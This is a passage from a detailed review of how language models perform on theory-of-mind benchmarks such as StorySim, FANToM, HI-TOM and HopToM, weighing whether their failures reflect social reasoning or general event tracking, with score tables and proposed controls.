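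These experiments also don't show what happens with three people. Sahin and colleagues point out that when a story has only two possible answers, it is hard to tell a pointer to a particular record from a general push towards the older or newer location. Telling them apart would require three or more locations, or a story in which Alice and Bob have different records of the same object.

### Whether the failure is social

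Keeping several versions of a fact apart is also useful outside stories about people. In a program, a second list can be an independent copy of the first or another name for it. If the first list changes, an independent copy keeps the old value, much as Sally keeps her old belief. Sahin and colleagues found a large overlap inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The pattern of attention heads involved correlated at 0.87 between beliefs and such programs, and at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

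On this evidence, "social" is the wrong label for the failure. A model that confuses what Ruth knows with what Omar knows might also confuse two versions of a spreadsheet, so training it on more stories about people might not be the best fix.

The reply is that deciding what goes into each character's record takes social judgement. The rules of a programming language determine whether changing one list also changes another, but no such rules determine whether a colleague was listening, a friend has already heard the news, or a guest took the hint. Psychologists regard understanding that "seeing leads to knowing" as a step towards theory of mind.

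SymbolicToM shows how hard it is to replace that judgement with a rule. Sclar and colleagues admit that, under their witness rule, a story that places Anne in the United States would make her a witness to everything that happens there. The program also records anyone who enters a room as learning every fact linked to it, so in the office story Lena would be recorded as knowing that the keys were in the drawer as soon as she walked in.

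Judging who knows what can require knowledge of how houses are laid out, as well as knowledge of people. In one ToMi story, Oliver moves an object while Ethan is in the kitchen, and the official answer is that Ethan thinks it is still in the basket. In a test with just 20 people, 80% gave that answer when Oliver moved a hat to a box. Only 20% did when he moved an apple to the pantry, because pantries are usually in or near kitchens and Ethan might have seen it arrive.

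*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that models have a shared social ability behind theory of mind and *pragmatics*, the skill of working out what people mean beyond their literal words. The study tested 48 open models, which answered directly, on 22 tests of theory of mind and 16 of pragmatics. Their average scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did.

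Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for units inside the models that respond differently to stories that require reasoning about minds than to similar stories that don't. They report "suggestive evidence" that theory of mind and pragmatics rely partly on the same mechanisms, as one would expect if models had learned something about people that they use in both kinds of task. But the two language tests cover grammar and whether one sentence follows from another, and neither requires much tracking of events, so a general ability to follow a situation could still account for part of the correlation.

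Both sides seem right, but about different steps. In ToMi, what a character knows usually depends on whether they were in the room. Models mostly got this step right but then failed to use the result, which looks like a general difficulty with keeping separate records. OmniToM's stories are more varied, and working out who has access to information often requires interpretation. There the models' weakness looks more social, as far as one can trust the labels.

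## Whether questions about minds are harder than matched questions about facts

If models have a specifically social weakness, they should do worse on questions about what people think than on equally hard questions about where people and things went. If they fail both kinds equally often, they have a general difficulty following events, which also appears in stories about people. GPT-3 did better on the factual questions in ToMi than on the belief questions, but the factual questions were much easier, so the gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

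### What a fair control needs

A matched factual question should be about the same story as the belief question, depend on the same event and have the same answer. In the office story, the belief question "Where does Omar think the keys are?" depends on event 2, when he moved them, and the answer is the shelf. "Where are the keys now?" is a poor control because it depends on event 3 and the answer is the box. "Where did Omar put the keys?" is a much better control because it also depends on event 2 and the answer is the shelf. If a model answers "shelf" to this question but "box" to the belief question, a failure to recall Omar's move doesn't explain the error.

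Even this control question is a little too easy, because it specifies which event to look for. To answer the belief question, the model must work out for itself that the relevant event is the last time Omar saw the keys. A fair control should therefore also require as much searching as the belief question.

As de Haan and colleagues explain, psychologists consider a task a valid test of theory of mind only if no easier process could account for a correct answer. The same standard should apply to failures, so a wrong answer is evidence of a social weakness only if nothing simpler, such as losing track of events in a long story, would explain it.

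### One hundred moves and three questions

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) makes the most careful attempt at a matched control with StorySim, which generates new stories on demand. The paper first appeared in June 2025 and now includes models from 2026.

Each story starts from a *storyboard*, which lists the characters, the places and the routes between them, the kind of action, the number of events, and a few events that must happen at set times. A program fills in the rest at random without contradicting the storyboard. In the main experiments, characters move between a hallway and several rooms, and anyone in a room can see where someone leaving it goes. The prompt explains these rules and adds that the story contains enough information to answer the question.

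For the comparison between minds and facts, the script goes like this. Alice, Bob and Charlie meet in a room, and Bob and Charlie see Alice leave for another one. Charlie later runs into Alice again without Bob. Alice then moves once more, alone. Random moves surround these events, for a total of 100. The researchers asked three kinds of question:

| What the question is about | Wording |
|---|---|
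| A character's belief | Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is? |
| People's movements | When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did she go? |
| Objects' movements | The same question about three objects that somebody outside the story moves around |

The correct answer is always the place Alice went after the first meeting. Bob doesn't know about the second meeting, so he has no reason to think Charlie has learned anything new. The belief question is second order, but its effective order is only 1 because the first meeting determines both layers of belief. The questions are about the same story and event, and they have the same answer.

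Getachew and Saparov gave 100 such stories to GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several sizes of Qwen 3.5. Every model did far worse on the belief questions than on the factual ones. The GPT and Qwen models did almost equally well on factual questions about people and about objects, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model overall, did much better on those about objects.

GPT-5.4 beat the much older GPT-4 by only 9 points on the belief questions. But with 100 stories per model, the margin of error on that difference could be as much as 14 points either way, so the true improvement might be anywhere from nothing to more than 20 points.

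It is also unclear how long GPT-5.4 could reason. Getachew and Saparov don't give its reasoning effort, which users can set anywhere from "none" to "high". In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test of legal citations, raising this setting from "none" to "high" increased GPT-5.4's recall on the hard items from 64% to 82%. The 9-point improvement is therefore poor evidence about what GPT-5.4 can do when it reasons at length.

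Twelve students who had never seen the task answered 50 belief questions each and averaged 96%, so people can generally work out the answers from the stories. The students didn't answer the matched factual questions, so their scores don't show whether people also find belief questions harder.

Getachew and Saparov conclude that a model's ability to follow events sets an upper limit on its ability to follow beliefs. This holds exactly for the Qwen models, which never got a belief question right after missing the factual one about the same story. It doesn't hold for GPT-5.4, which missed 19 factual questions but got the matching belief question right in 10 of those cases. Lucky guesses among about six places would explain only three or four of the 10, so GPT-5.4 must sometimes have misread the factual question or approached the two questions differently.

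### Wrong rooms, refusals and unfinished reasoning

In related experiments, Getachew and Saparov tested GPT-4 and two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and sorted their wrong answers to belief questions by type.

GPT-4 most often failed by replying that there was not enough information, despite the assurance in the prompt. R1 most often reached its length limit before answering. In one example, its output numbers the moves, states that a character has entered the same room twice, raises the possibility of a mistake in the story, and begins rechecking, but is cut off at move 54 with no answer. The researchers tried a dozen versions of the prompt, but none helped much.

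When the models answered wrongly, they most often named the room where the characters first met instead of the room one of them then left for. On second-order questions, o3-mini made this mistake far more often than the others. It scored highest of all the models tested on first-order questions and lowest on second-order ones.

These mistakes seem to differ from those on ToMi, where GPT-3 tended to name the beans' real location. If models were confusing Bob's belief with reality, they should have named the last room Alice entered, especially when she had entered it recently. Getachew and Saparov varied the gap between the move Bob saw and the one he missed, and found no significant sign of this. A model that names the meeting room has found the right meeting but failed to follow the story one step further, which seems more like an error in tracking events than a failure to understand Bob.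 Nobody sorted the wrong answers to the factual questions in the same way, so it isn't known whether models make the same error there.

### More characters in the same number of moves

Getachew and Saparov tested whether first-order questions get harder when more characters are involved. They kept every story at 100 moves and increased the number of people who made them, which had a negligible effect on the belief scores of GPT-4 and R1. If models struggle because each character has a separate view of events, adding characters should have lowered those scores.

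The experiment shows that adding bystanders doesn't hurt a model's performance, but it doesn't test whether a model can follow many people whose beliefs all matter. The extra people only wander about, and the question still concerns one person's belief about one other person, so a model can ignore everybody else.

On the matching factual questions, GPT-4 did badly with few characters and improved markedly as their number grew. Getachew and Saparov suggest that having more people in the prompt leads the model to track events better. Another possibility is that the factual question may be ambiguous when there are few characters, because Bob and Alice are then more likely to have shared a room by chance before the scripted meeting. If they did, "When Bob was in the same room as Alice, where did she go?" fits more than one occasion. The belief question avoids this problem because only the last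 occasion matters.

### What the factual question gives away

StorySim's factual question has a bigger flaw as a control. It specifies which moment to look for, the time when Bob and Charlie were both with Alice. The belief question doesn't mention a meeting, so the model has to work out that it needs the last moment when Bob could see both Alice and Charlie, and then find it among 100 moves. Part of the gap may therefore come from the harder search.

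Working out which moment matters is arguably theory of mind in itself, since a reader who doesn't connect seeing with knowing won't know what to search for. But once a reader knows that rule, applying it to 100 moves is mostly a matter of keeping track, and the prompt comes close to stating the rule. R1's unfinished answer suggests that it had identified what to look for. It tried to find when two characters were last in the same room, but lost track before finding the answer.

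On ExploreToM, by contrast, GPT-4o did worse on the questions that had the same answer for every character. The Decoder's *Language models still can't pass complex theory of mind tests, Meta shows* describes this as models struggling even more with tracking events than with theory of mind. The questions weren't matched in pairs, so the result doesn't refute StorySim, but it does show that the direction of the gap can depend on which factual questions researchers choose.

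### People who leave a conversation

FANToM approaches the same problem through conversation. In one of its 256 dialogues, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Kim and colleagues then ask several kinds of question:

- **Fact:** What breed is Linda's dog?
- **Belief:** What breed would Kailey think it is? (She doesn't know.)
- **Answerability:** Who could answer the question about the breed?
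- **Information access:** Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this?

Kim and colleagues chose conversation because stories often state what characters know. A narrator may say that Carlos didn't see the apple move and so doesn't know where it is. People rarely say such things in conversation, so the model has to infer what each person knows from who was there. An older language model wrote the dialogues, and GPT-4 wrote the questions. Crowd workers then checked the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions, and the researchers removed the question sets that the workers marked as wrong, about 9%.

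The factual and belief questions cover the same topic in the same conversation but have different answers, so they aren't a matched pair. The scores aren't on the same scale either, because Kim and colleagues measured word overlap for facts and accuracy for beliefs. Even so, general reading ability doesn't easily explain the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It had the best factual score of any model, 78%, but only 29% of its open-ended answers about beliefs were correct, and it kept attributing facts to people who had missed them.

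In FANToM, Kim and colleagues gave models either the relevant part of a conversation or the whole of it, which was nearly twice as long. With the whole conversation, the June 2023 GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 63% to 61% on factual questions, but from 65% to 54% on open-ended belief questions. The extra text hardly affected its ability to find the dog's breed, but made it harder to work out who had been there to hear about it. This gives good reason to suspect that difficulty searching the text accounts for some of the gap in StorySim, where the stories are also long and the factual question specifies what to look for.

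### FANToM scores since 2023

The table gives all-correct scores. They leave out the open-ended belief question, so that models can be compared with people.

| Respondent | Year | How they answered | All related questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June version | 2023 | Directly | 12% |
| GPT-4, June version | 2023 | Chain-of-thought prompting | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Not stated | 67% |
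| Graduate students | 2023 | On the short conversations | 88% |

Lukas Frei obtained the GPT-5.5 score by re-running a sample of 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets for *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. Frei replaced the original grading program with a small language model, so fairer grading could explain part of the rise since 2023, though surely not most of it.

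The remaining gap of 20 points probably overstates the difference between GPT-5.5 and people. The students answered only 32 sets, so their true score could be anywhere between about 72% and 95%. They also answered only three kinds of question per set, while models had to get five kinds right. Kim and colleagues thought it redundant to ask the students yes-or-no versions after asking for lists. A respondent who is right 95% of the time on each kind, with random mistakes, would pass 86% of sets with three kinds and 77% with five.

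Some answers marked wrong aren't errors. In one conversation, Elena leaves, Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about his family's New Year tradition, since she wasn't there when he described it. A model gave the arguably better answer that he thinks she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

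Other errors are real. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard Josue talk about volunteering in Ecuador, but Nathaniel arrived after that part of the conversation. GPT-5.5 often made the opposite mistake, leaving people off the list of those who knew something unless the conversation explicitly confirmed that they did. In 2023, models mostly erred by listing people who didn't know. GPT-5.5's caution resembles GPT-4's reluctance to say whether Lisa knew about the curtains.

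The newest scores come from *ABACUS* (Wang and Zang, November 2026), which tested Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning setting. It used its own selection of FANToM questions, pairing a fact that a person had heard with one that the same person had missed. A model that always answered "she doesn't know" would fail every pair.

| Kind of question | Single questions right | Both in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
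| Belief | 84.5% | 70% |
| Answerability | 73.5% | 52% |
| Information access | 73.0% | 50% |

Kimi K3 did better on questions about beliefs than on questions about who had heard what. This is odd, because to say what Kailey believes about the dog, a model should first have to work out whether she heard about it. Frei found the same pattern and attributed it to format, since a list is harder than a choice between two options. Format can't be the whole reason, because Wang and Zang's questions are about one person at a time. Perhaps the options in the belief questions give away part of the answer.

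Wang and Zang's main experiment shows how far a belief question can be broken down into simpler ones. In one story, Tanya sees that the tide is low, an earthquake raises the water, and she notices. A program asks a small model, Kev-4B, what Tanya first believed, what the state of the water is now, and whether she became aware of the change. It then scores each possible answer *a* as

*s*(*a*) = (1 − *w*) *p*₀(*a*) + *w* *p*₁(*a*),

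where *p*₀ is the probability the model gives to *a* as her first belief, *p*₁ the probability it gives to *a* as the current state, and *w* its confidence that she noticed. If *w* is 0.9, the answer will nearly always be the current state, "high". If *w* is 0.1, it will nearly always be "low".

Programs of this general kind raised Kev-4B's accuracy on FANToM's belief questions from 61% to 89.5%, above Kimi K3's score. They raised its accuracy on information access only from 57.5% to 71%. Much of the difficulty of the belief questions therefore seems to come from combining simple judgements, which a program can do. The most social part of the task, judging whether somebody took in a piece of information, is harder to hand over to a program.

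### Intentions and roads not taken

Social questions also differ greatly from one another. For *SocialReasonBench*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote 532 multiple-choice questions about clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player's choices lead to different storylines. They could therefore ask what would have happened if a character had acted differently, and check the answer against the storyline in which the character did. To stop models from relying on what they had read about the game, they replaced its names, so that Connor became "Agent Alpha".

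The table shows results for three of the seven kinds of question. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. Models had to pick an option before explaining it.

| Respondent | Input | What a character intends | What would have happened otherwise | What earlier event led to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video with sound | 93% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Video with sound | 84% | 62% | 71% |
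| Gemini 3 Flash | Video with sound | 80% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 32 still frames | 85% | 50% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 still frames | 82% | 56% | 59% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 32 still frames | 76% | 42% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Video with sound | 73% | 36% | 38% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Video with sound | 61% | 26% | 27% |
| ARC-Hunyuan-Video | Video with sound | 24% | 22% | 31% |

Most models were much better at recognising intentions than at working out the consequences of a different choice. However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and when Huang and colleagues grouped similar kinds of question, the drop was not statistically significant for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model overall. The human scores came from five of the paper's authors, so they may slightly overstate how well people do.

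In one scene, Agent Alpha sends away a police helicopter during a confrontation with Agent Beta. When asked what would have happened if Alpha had refused to do so, GPT-4o chose an answer about the wind from the rotors. The right answer was psychological, because in the game the helicopter's presence makes Beta more agitated. GPT-4o's choice of a physical effect looks like a social mistake, but models might do just as badly on "what if" questions about machinery or the weather. SocialReasonBench has no such questions for comparison.

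StorySim gives a reason to doubt that intentions are inherently easy to infer. Every model scored lowest on another of its tasks, in which the model reads a list of people's moves from room to room and has to work out whom Bob is trying to follow. A character's aim in a clip from the game may be plain from what he says and does in a minute and a half, whereas Bob's aim can be inferred only from a pattern of moves. Difficulty may therefore depend more on how much a model has to track than on whether the question is about a mind.

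### A control that could settle the question

A decisive test would separate the cost of searching from the cost of thinking about minds. It could borrow the idea of the outdated photograph. Suppose Bob carries a tracker that records where people go whenever they leave a room he is in. The tracker's record of Alice goes out of date at exactly the same moment as Bob's belief about her. Researchers could then ask four questions about each story, all with the same answer:

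| | The question points to the meeting | The model has to find the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracker** | When Bob was last with Alice, where did his tracker record her going? | Where does Bob's tracker show Alice? |
| **Belief** | Bob last saw Alice when they met in room 4. Where does he think she is? | Where does Bob think Alice is? |

StorySim's comparison runs diagonally across this table, from a factual question that points to the meeting to a belief question that doesn't. Let *A* be a model's score on the top-left question, *B* its score on the top-right one and *C* its score on the bottom-right one. Then

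*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*).

The first bracket is the drop in accuracy from having to search, and the second is the drop from dealing with a belief instead of a record. If a model scored 80%, 58% and 50%, for example, searching would account for 22 of the 30 percentage points lost, and the belief for only 8. The bottom-left question provides a check, because if the drop from dealing with a belief is real, it should appear there too.

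If models scored equally well on *B* and *C* over many stories, that would considerably strengthen the view that they have trouble keeping separate records, and would leave little in these stories for a specifically social weakness to explain. If scores on *C* stayed well below those on *B*, that would be the best evidence so far that beliefs themselves are hard for models. People would also need to answer all four questions, and each model would need to take the test with and without extended reasoning, because a model that can write out the moves may find the meeting easily and make mistakes only about the belief.

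## Whether the difficulty grows with the number of characters or with beliefs about beliefs

Stories with more characters usually have more events that change what somebody believes, and researchers tend to ask questions about them that involve more levels of beliefs about beliefs. If a model does badly on such a story, any of these three differences could be the cause.

Small changes to the office story can vary the number of people, events and nested beliefs separately. If a cleaner works in the room all day, the story has one more person, but it is no harder to say where Omar thinks the keys are. Moving the keys twice more while Omar watches adds events but no people. The question "Where does Ruth think Omar thinks Ruth thinks the keys are?" nests three beliefs but involves only two people.

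### More people in the room

When Getachew and Saparov put more people into stories of a fixed length, GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 did about as well as before on first-order questions. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) found that GPT-4o did worse as groups grew.

Liang and Nakamura's benchmark, SocialMindChange, has 1,200 groups of four people, each followed through five connected scenes. In a typical group, one person needs support, a second tries to provide it, and the other two help or compete. Liang and Nakamura describe the model as playing one of the characters, but all the scored questions are multiple choice. Some are about what the supporter should say next. Others are about how or why several people's beliefs, feelings and intentions will change as a result, or which five-step plan would lead to a given ending.

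GPT-4o answered 48.9% of the questions correctly. Its score fell to 45.3% when the researchers added one bystander with a role of their own, and to 37.5% when they added two.

| | StorySim | SocialMindChange |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o |
| What an added person does | Walks from room to room | Plays a part in the group |
| Story length | 100 moves | Five scenes of dialogue |
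| Whose minds matter | One person's | Often several people's |
| Effect of adding people | Negligible | 48.9% → 45.3% → 37.5% |

These results are compatible, because the extra people in StorySim have nothing to do with the answer. In SocialMindChange, an extra person can affect how everyone else reacts, so the model may have to track one more person's mental state.

But an extra person probably also makes the dialogue longer, and length alone can lower scores. Liang and Nakamura tested this by adding scenes instead of people. With seven scenes, GPT-4o scored 46% on what changed between the first two and only 21% on what changed between the third and fourth. The 21% rose to 35% when the researchers deleted everything after the fourth scene, so the later dialogue had made it harder to work out what happened earlier.

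The human comparison doesn't settle the matter either. Five graduate students averaged 76.6%, but they were tested only on groups of four, so we don't know how much people's scores would fall with six. The other results also call for some caution, because DeepSeek-V2 scored 4%, far below what guessing should give on a multiple-choice test. This suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format.

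### Counting changes instead of people

Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, propose measuring a question's difficulty by the number of changes a reader has to track. A change might be a move, or someone leaving and so losing sight of the object. If *T* is the number of changes to the thing the question is about, and *T*ₒ the number of changes to some other thing *o*, the complexity is

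*T* + *τ* Σ *T*ₒ.

The discount *τ* reflects the idea that a reader only has to notice that an irrelevant change is irrelevant. Huang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.2 and labelled 50 questions from each of five benchmarks by hand. The table uses their average counts with *τ* set to 0.1, and the best chain-of-thought scores they report for models from 2024 or earlier. MindGames is a set of logic puzzles about who knows what. The altered false-belief stories are from Shapira and colleagues.

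| Benchmark | Relevant changes | Other changes | Complexity | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 74% |
| MindGames | 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 55% |
| ToMi | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 63% |
| Altered false-belief stories | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 71% |
| FANToM | 2.4 | 59.4 | 8.4 | 40% |

Huang and colleagues report a strong correlation between benchmark complexity and models' error rates. Models did best on the simplest benchmark and worst on the most complex, but across the other three, their scores rose with complexity. Most of FANToM's complexity comes from irrelevant changes, and without them it would count as simpler than ToMi.

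The measure helps explain why adding people made no difference in StorySim. A story with a hundred moves has roughly the same complexity however many people make them. The measure is less informative about beliefs about beliefs, because Huang and colleagues didn't test it on higher-order questions.

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, object that the number of things to track depends on who is counting. A person looking at a Picasso portrait sees one face, while an alien who had never seen a face might see a dozen unrelated shapes. Effective order has the same weakness in principle, because someone has to decide what counts as one event, but that decision is easy when the story is about where an object is.

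Yi and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty comes from tracking events. They had GPT-4o turn each story into a starting situation and a list of actions, such as moving, opening or telling. A program carried out the actions one by one, rejected any that were impossible, and recorded the state of the world after each. GPT-4o answered the question from that record. The table compares GPT-4o's scores on two benchmarks, one about a single person moving around a home and one about several people who act and talk.

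| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought prompting | With a list of actions | With the program's record | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA (one person) | 61% | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| MuMa-ToM (several people) | 42% | 80% | 89% | 94% |

Without help, GPT-4o scored about 20 points lower on the stories with several people, but the difference disappeared once it had a list of actions. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of characters. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o's main trouble with more characters was working out who did what from the text.

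GPT-4o still made mistakes when it had the program's record. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of these mistakes, and in 27 the record was right but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one story, Karen sees some chips in the microwave and leaves them there, and GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for chips.

### The same question in two stories

A question can become much harder while the people, the events and the number of nested beliefs stay the same. Suppose Max joins Ruth, Omar and Lena in the office, and somebody moves the keys into the drawer, then onto the shelf, then into the box and finally into Ruth's bag. The fourth-order question is "Where does Ruth think Omar thinks Lena thinks Max thinks the keys are?"

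In one version, all four people stay and watch every move. In the other, Max leaves after the first move, Lena after the second and Omar after the third, and everyone still in the room sees each of them leave. Ruth makes the last move alone. To find the effective order, a reader starts with "Ruth thinks", adds one layer of the question at a time, and finds the latest event that determines the answer at each step.

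| Chain | Everyone stays | People leave one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth thinks | bag (move 4) | bag (move 4) |
| Ruth thinks Omar thinks | bag (move 4) | box (move 3) |
| Ruth thinks Omar thinks Lena thinks | bag (move 4) | shelf (move 2) |
| Ruth thinks Omar thinks Lena thinks Max thinks | bag (move 4) | drawer (move 1) |

You et al. call these chains the *prefixes* of the question. The effective order, *r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}|, is the number of different events that determine them. When everyone stays, the set is {4}, so *r* = 1, and a reader who ignored three of the four people would still answer correctly. When people leave one by one, the set is {4, 3, 2, 1}, so *r* = 4. This equals the number of layers, so the question has what You et al. call *full effective order*.

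A question can have full effective order and still allow a shortcut. In the second version, Max thinks the keys are in the drawer, so a reader could ignore Ruth, report Max's own belief, and get the right answer. This shortcut fails if Max secretly watches the last move through the window. He then knows that the keys are in the bag, but Ruth doesn't know that he knows, so the right answer is still "drawer", while a reader who considered only Max's own belief would say "bag".

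### What earlier benchmarks measured

The HI-TOM benchmark looks like a good test of beliefs about beliefs, because every story has five people, whatever the order of the question. GPT-4's joint accuracy in June 2023 was nearly perfect at order zero but nearly zero at order four.

Joint accuracy exaggerates the fall, because it counts an answer as correct only if the model also got all the lower-order questions about the story right. When each answer is scored separately, GPT-4 got 58% of all the questions right when answering directly and 60% with chain-of-thought prompting. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* notes that each question has 15 options, so guessing would score about 7%.

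*HI-TOM* also shows that extra events can lower accuracy even when the number of people and the order of belief stay fixed. In half the stories, people make false claims about where an object is. A listener is supposed to believe a claim only if the speaker left the room after the listener did, and so might know more. As the number of false claims rose from zero to four, GPT-4's joint accuracy fell by 32 points on first-order questions and by 11 on fourth-order ones, where it started lower. Unlike other events, though, a lie also requires the model to apply the rule about whom to trust.

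You and colleagues checked how many questions at the highest level of each benchmark have full effective order:

| Benchmark | Stacked beliefs | Questions checked | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| HI-TOM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of HI-TOM's 120 fourth-order questions have full effective order, and 89 depend on at most two events. In 85% of them, the answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter chain of beliefs.

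In HI-TOM, 54% of the collapsed layers collapse because two people saw the same last event, as when everyone stays in the office. Another 33% collapse because someone left and came back without missing anything, as when nobody touched the keys. The remaining 13% collapse because the story states what one person thinks another believes.

Given the audit, GPT-4's steep decline in the 2023 results can't be taken as a measure of how well it handles four separate perspectives. The average number of events behind a HI-TOM question rises only from 1.40 to 2.07 between second and fourth order. The joint scoring and inconsistent answers in the key each account for some of the decline. The wording may also contribute, since a sentence with four "thinks" is hard to parse even when the story is simple.

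### How models do when every layer counts

For HopToM, You and colleagues planned who would know what before they wrote the stories, so that every main question would have full effective order. They started with ten plots involving things like secret observation, lies, misunderstandings and late arrivals. They wrote ten versions of each plot with different names, settings and objects, and each version as both prose and a script. Each of the 200 texts has five main questions, from first to fifth order, and four control questions with the same wording but an easier route to the answer. The models had to answer in their own words.

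The table shows scores on the main questions in September 2026. The models answered directly, without extended thinking.

| Respondent | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
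| Average of the four models | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| People, without rereading | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

With extended thinking, the models' average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth, roughly three times their scores without it.

The decline is uneven. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did better at third order than at second, and two models did better at fifth order than at fourth. You et al. suggest that the deepest questions may be slightly easier to guess, because their answers tend to be places mentioned early in the story. Another reason is probably that the 200 questions at each order are variations on only ten puzzles, so one unusually easy or hard puzzle can shift a score by up to 10 points. The large drop between first and fourth order is much more reliable than any difference between neighbouring orders.

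When You and colleagues gave models seven options instead of asking open-ended questions about the prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the main and control questions together rose from 34.0% to 92.4%. GPT-6 Sol gained 3 points, Gemini 3 Flash gained 10 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 6. Options let a model rule out wrong answers, but all four models had the same options, so elimination alone doesn't explain why only Claude improved so much. Whatever the reason, Claude's low open-ended scores are weak evidence that it can't work out the answers.

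### Stacked beliefs are hard for people too

The people in the table were 20 adults from a Chinese online panel. They each read three stories and couldn't look back at the text while answering. They got 33.3% of the main questions right, but only 4 of 60 at fourth order. They did much better on the fourth-order control questions, getting 41.7% right, so the number of "thinks" in the question wasn't the only thing that made it hard.

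Psychologists once thought that people could follow about five nested mental states, far more than the one or two steps they manage in other kinds of recursive thinking. In *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues suspected that people could pass the usual tests by working out only some of the levels. When they rewrote the questions to prevent this, accuracy at the fifth level fell from 80% to 17%. In a second experiment, accuracy was 15%, but 45% among people given large bonuses for accuracy, unlimited time and help with a strategy.

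These results leave little support for the claim that failing on deeply stacked beliefs is a weakness specific to machines. People's performance declines just as steeply, and effort helps them much as extended thinking helps models. A low score on fourth-order beliefs doesn't by itself show that a model differs from people, though it may differ in other ways.

The HopToM results also don't show that models are better than people at this kind of reasoning, because only the models could see the stories while answering. Adults rarely fail ordinary first-order questions, yet these participants got only 58.3% of them right, so they must have made many of their mistakes because they forgot the story. People who could reread the stories and take notes would be a much better comparison for a model that can think at length.

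### Answering a shorter question

You et al. also studied what leads models to wrong answers, using two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, which answered directly. Many of the wrong answers would have been right for a shorter version of the question. In the story where people leave one by one, a model making this mistake would leave Max out and answer "shelf", which is where Ruth thinks Omar thinks Lena thinks the keys are.

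At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's mistakes and 50% of Qwen's fitted this pattern, though some of these matches could be coincidence. In the office story, all three wrong places are answers to shorter questions, so any wrong choice would look like a dropped layer. HopToM's stories contain other events as well, but chance could still produce many matches.

A second experiment deals with this problem. You et al. hid one paragraph of the story at a time from the part of the model's processing that reads the question and produces the answer. They measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. A large drop means the model was relying on the hidden paragraph.

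When Qwen had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settled the full question made its answer more than 160,000 times less likely (a drop of about 12 in natural log-probability). Hiding a paragraph that settled only a question with a shorter chain made hardly any difference. When a wrong answer would have been correct for a shorter question, hiding the paragraph that settled that shorter question had the largest effect in 90% of Qwen's cases and 81% of Gemma's, while hiding the paragraph that contained the right answer changed almost nothing.

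In the office example, a model that answers "shelf" has probably found the second move and used it correctly, but answered as if the question were about Lena instead of Max. This is good evidence that the mistakes are systematic, but it comes from two mid-sized models without extended thinking. The larger models in the table may make different mistakes.

Shortcuts greatly helped the same two models on main questions from second order up. Gemma got 64% right and Qwen got 56% when some shortcut led to the answer, but both got 10% when none did.

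### Letting a program follow the chain

If models go wrong by stopping too early in the chain, a program could follow the chain for them. You and colleagues built one called HopTrace, which works like this:

1. A language model reads the story once and writes a record of each event: where the object went, who saw it, who knew that the others saw it, and whose beliefs changed.
2. To answer a question, the program takes the first person named and searches the records backwards from the end of the story for the latest one that settles what that person thinks.
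3. It adds the next person and searches again from the end, and so on until it reaches the full question.
4. It reports the place given in the last record it found.

The records must show when one character knows what another saw but not the reverse. If Max secretly watches Ruth put the keys in her bag, the record must say that Max knows Ruth saw the move, but not that Ruth knows Max saw it. Accuracy fell by 23.5 points when You and colleagues removed such distinctions.

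The table shows averages for the same four models on the prose stories. You et al. report extended-thinking scores only for the two highest orders.

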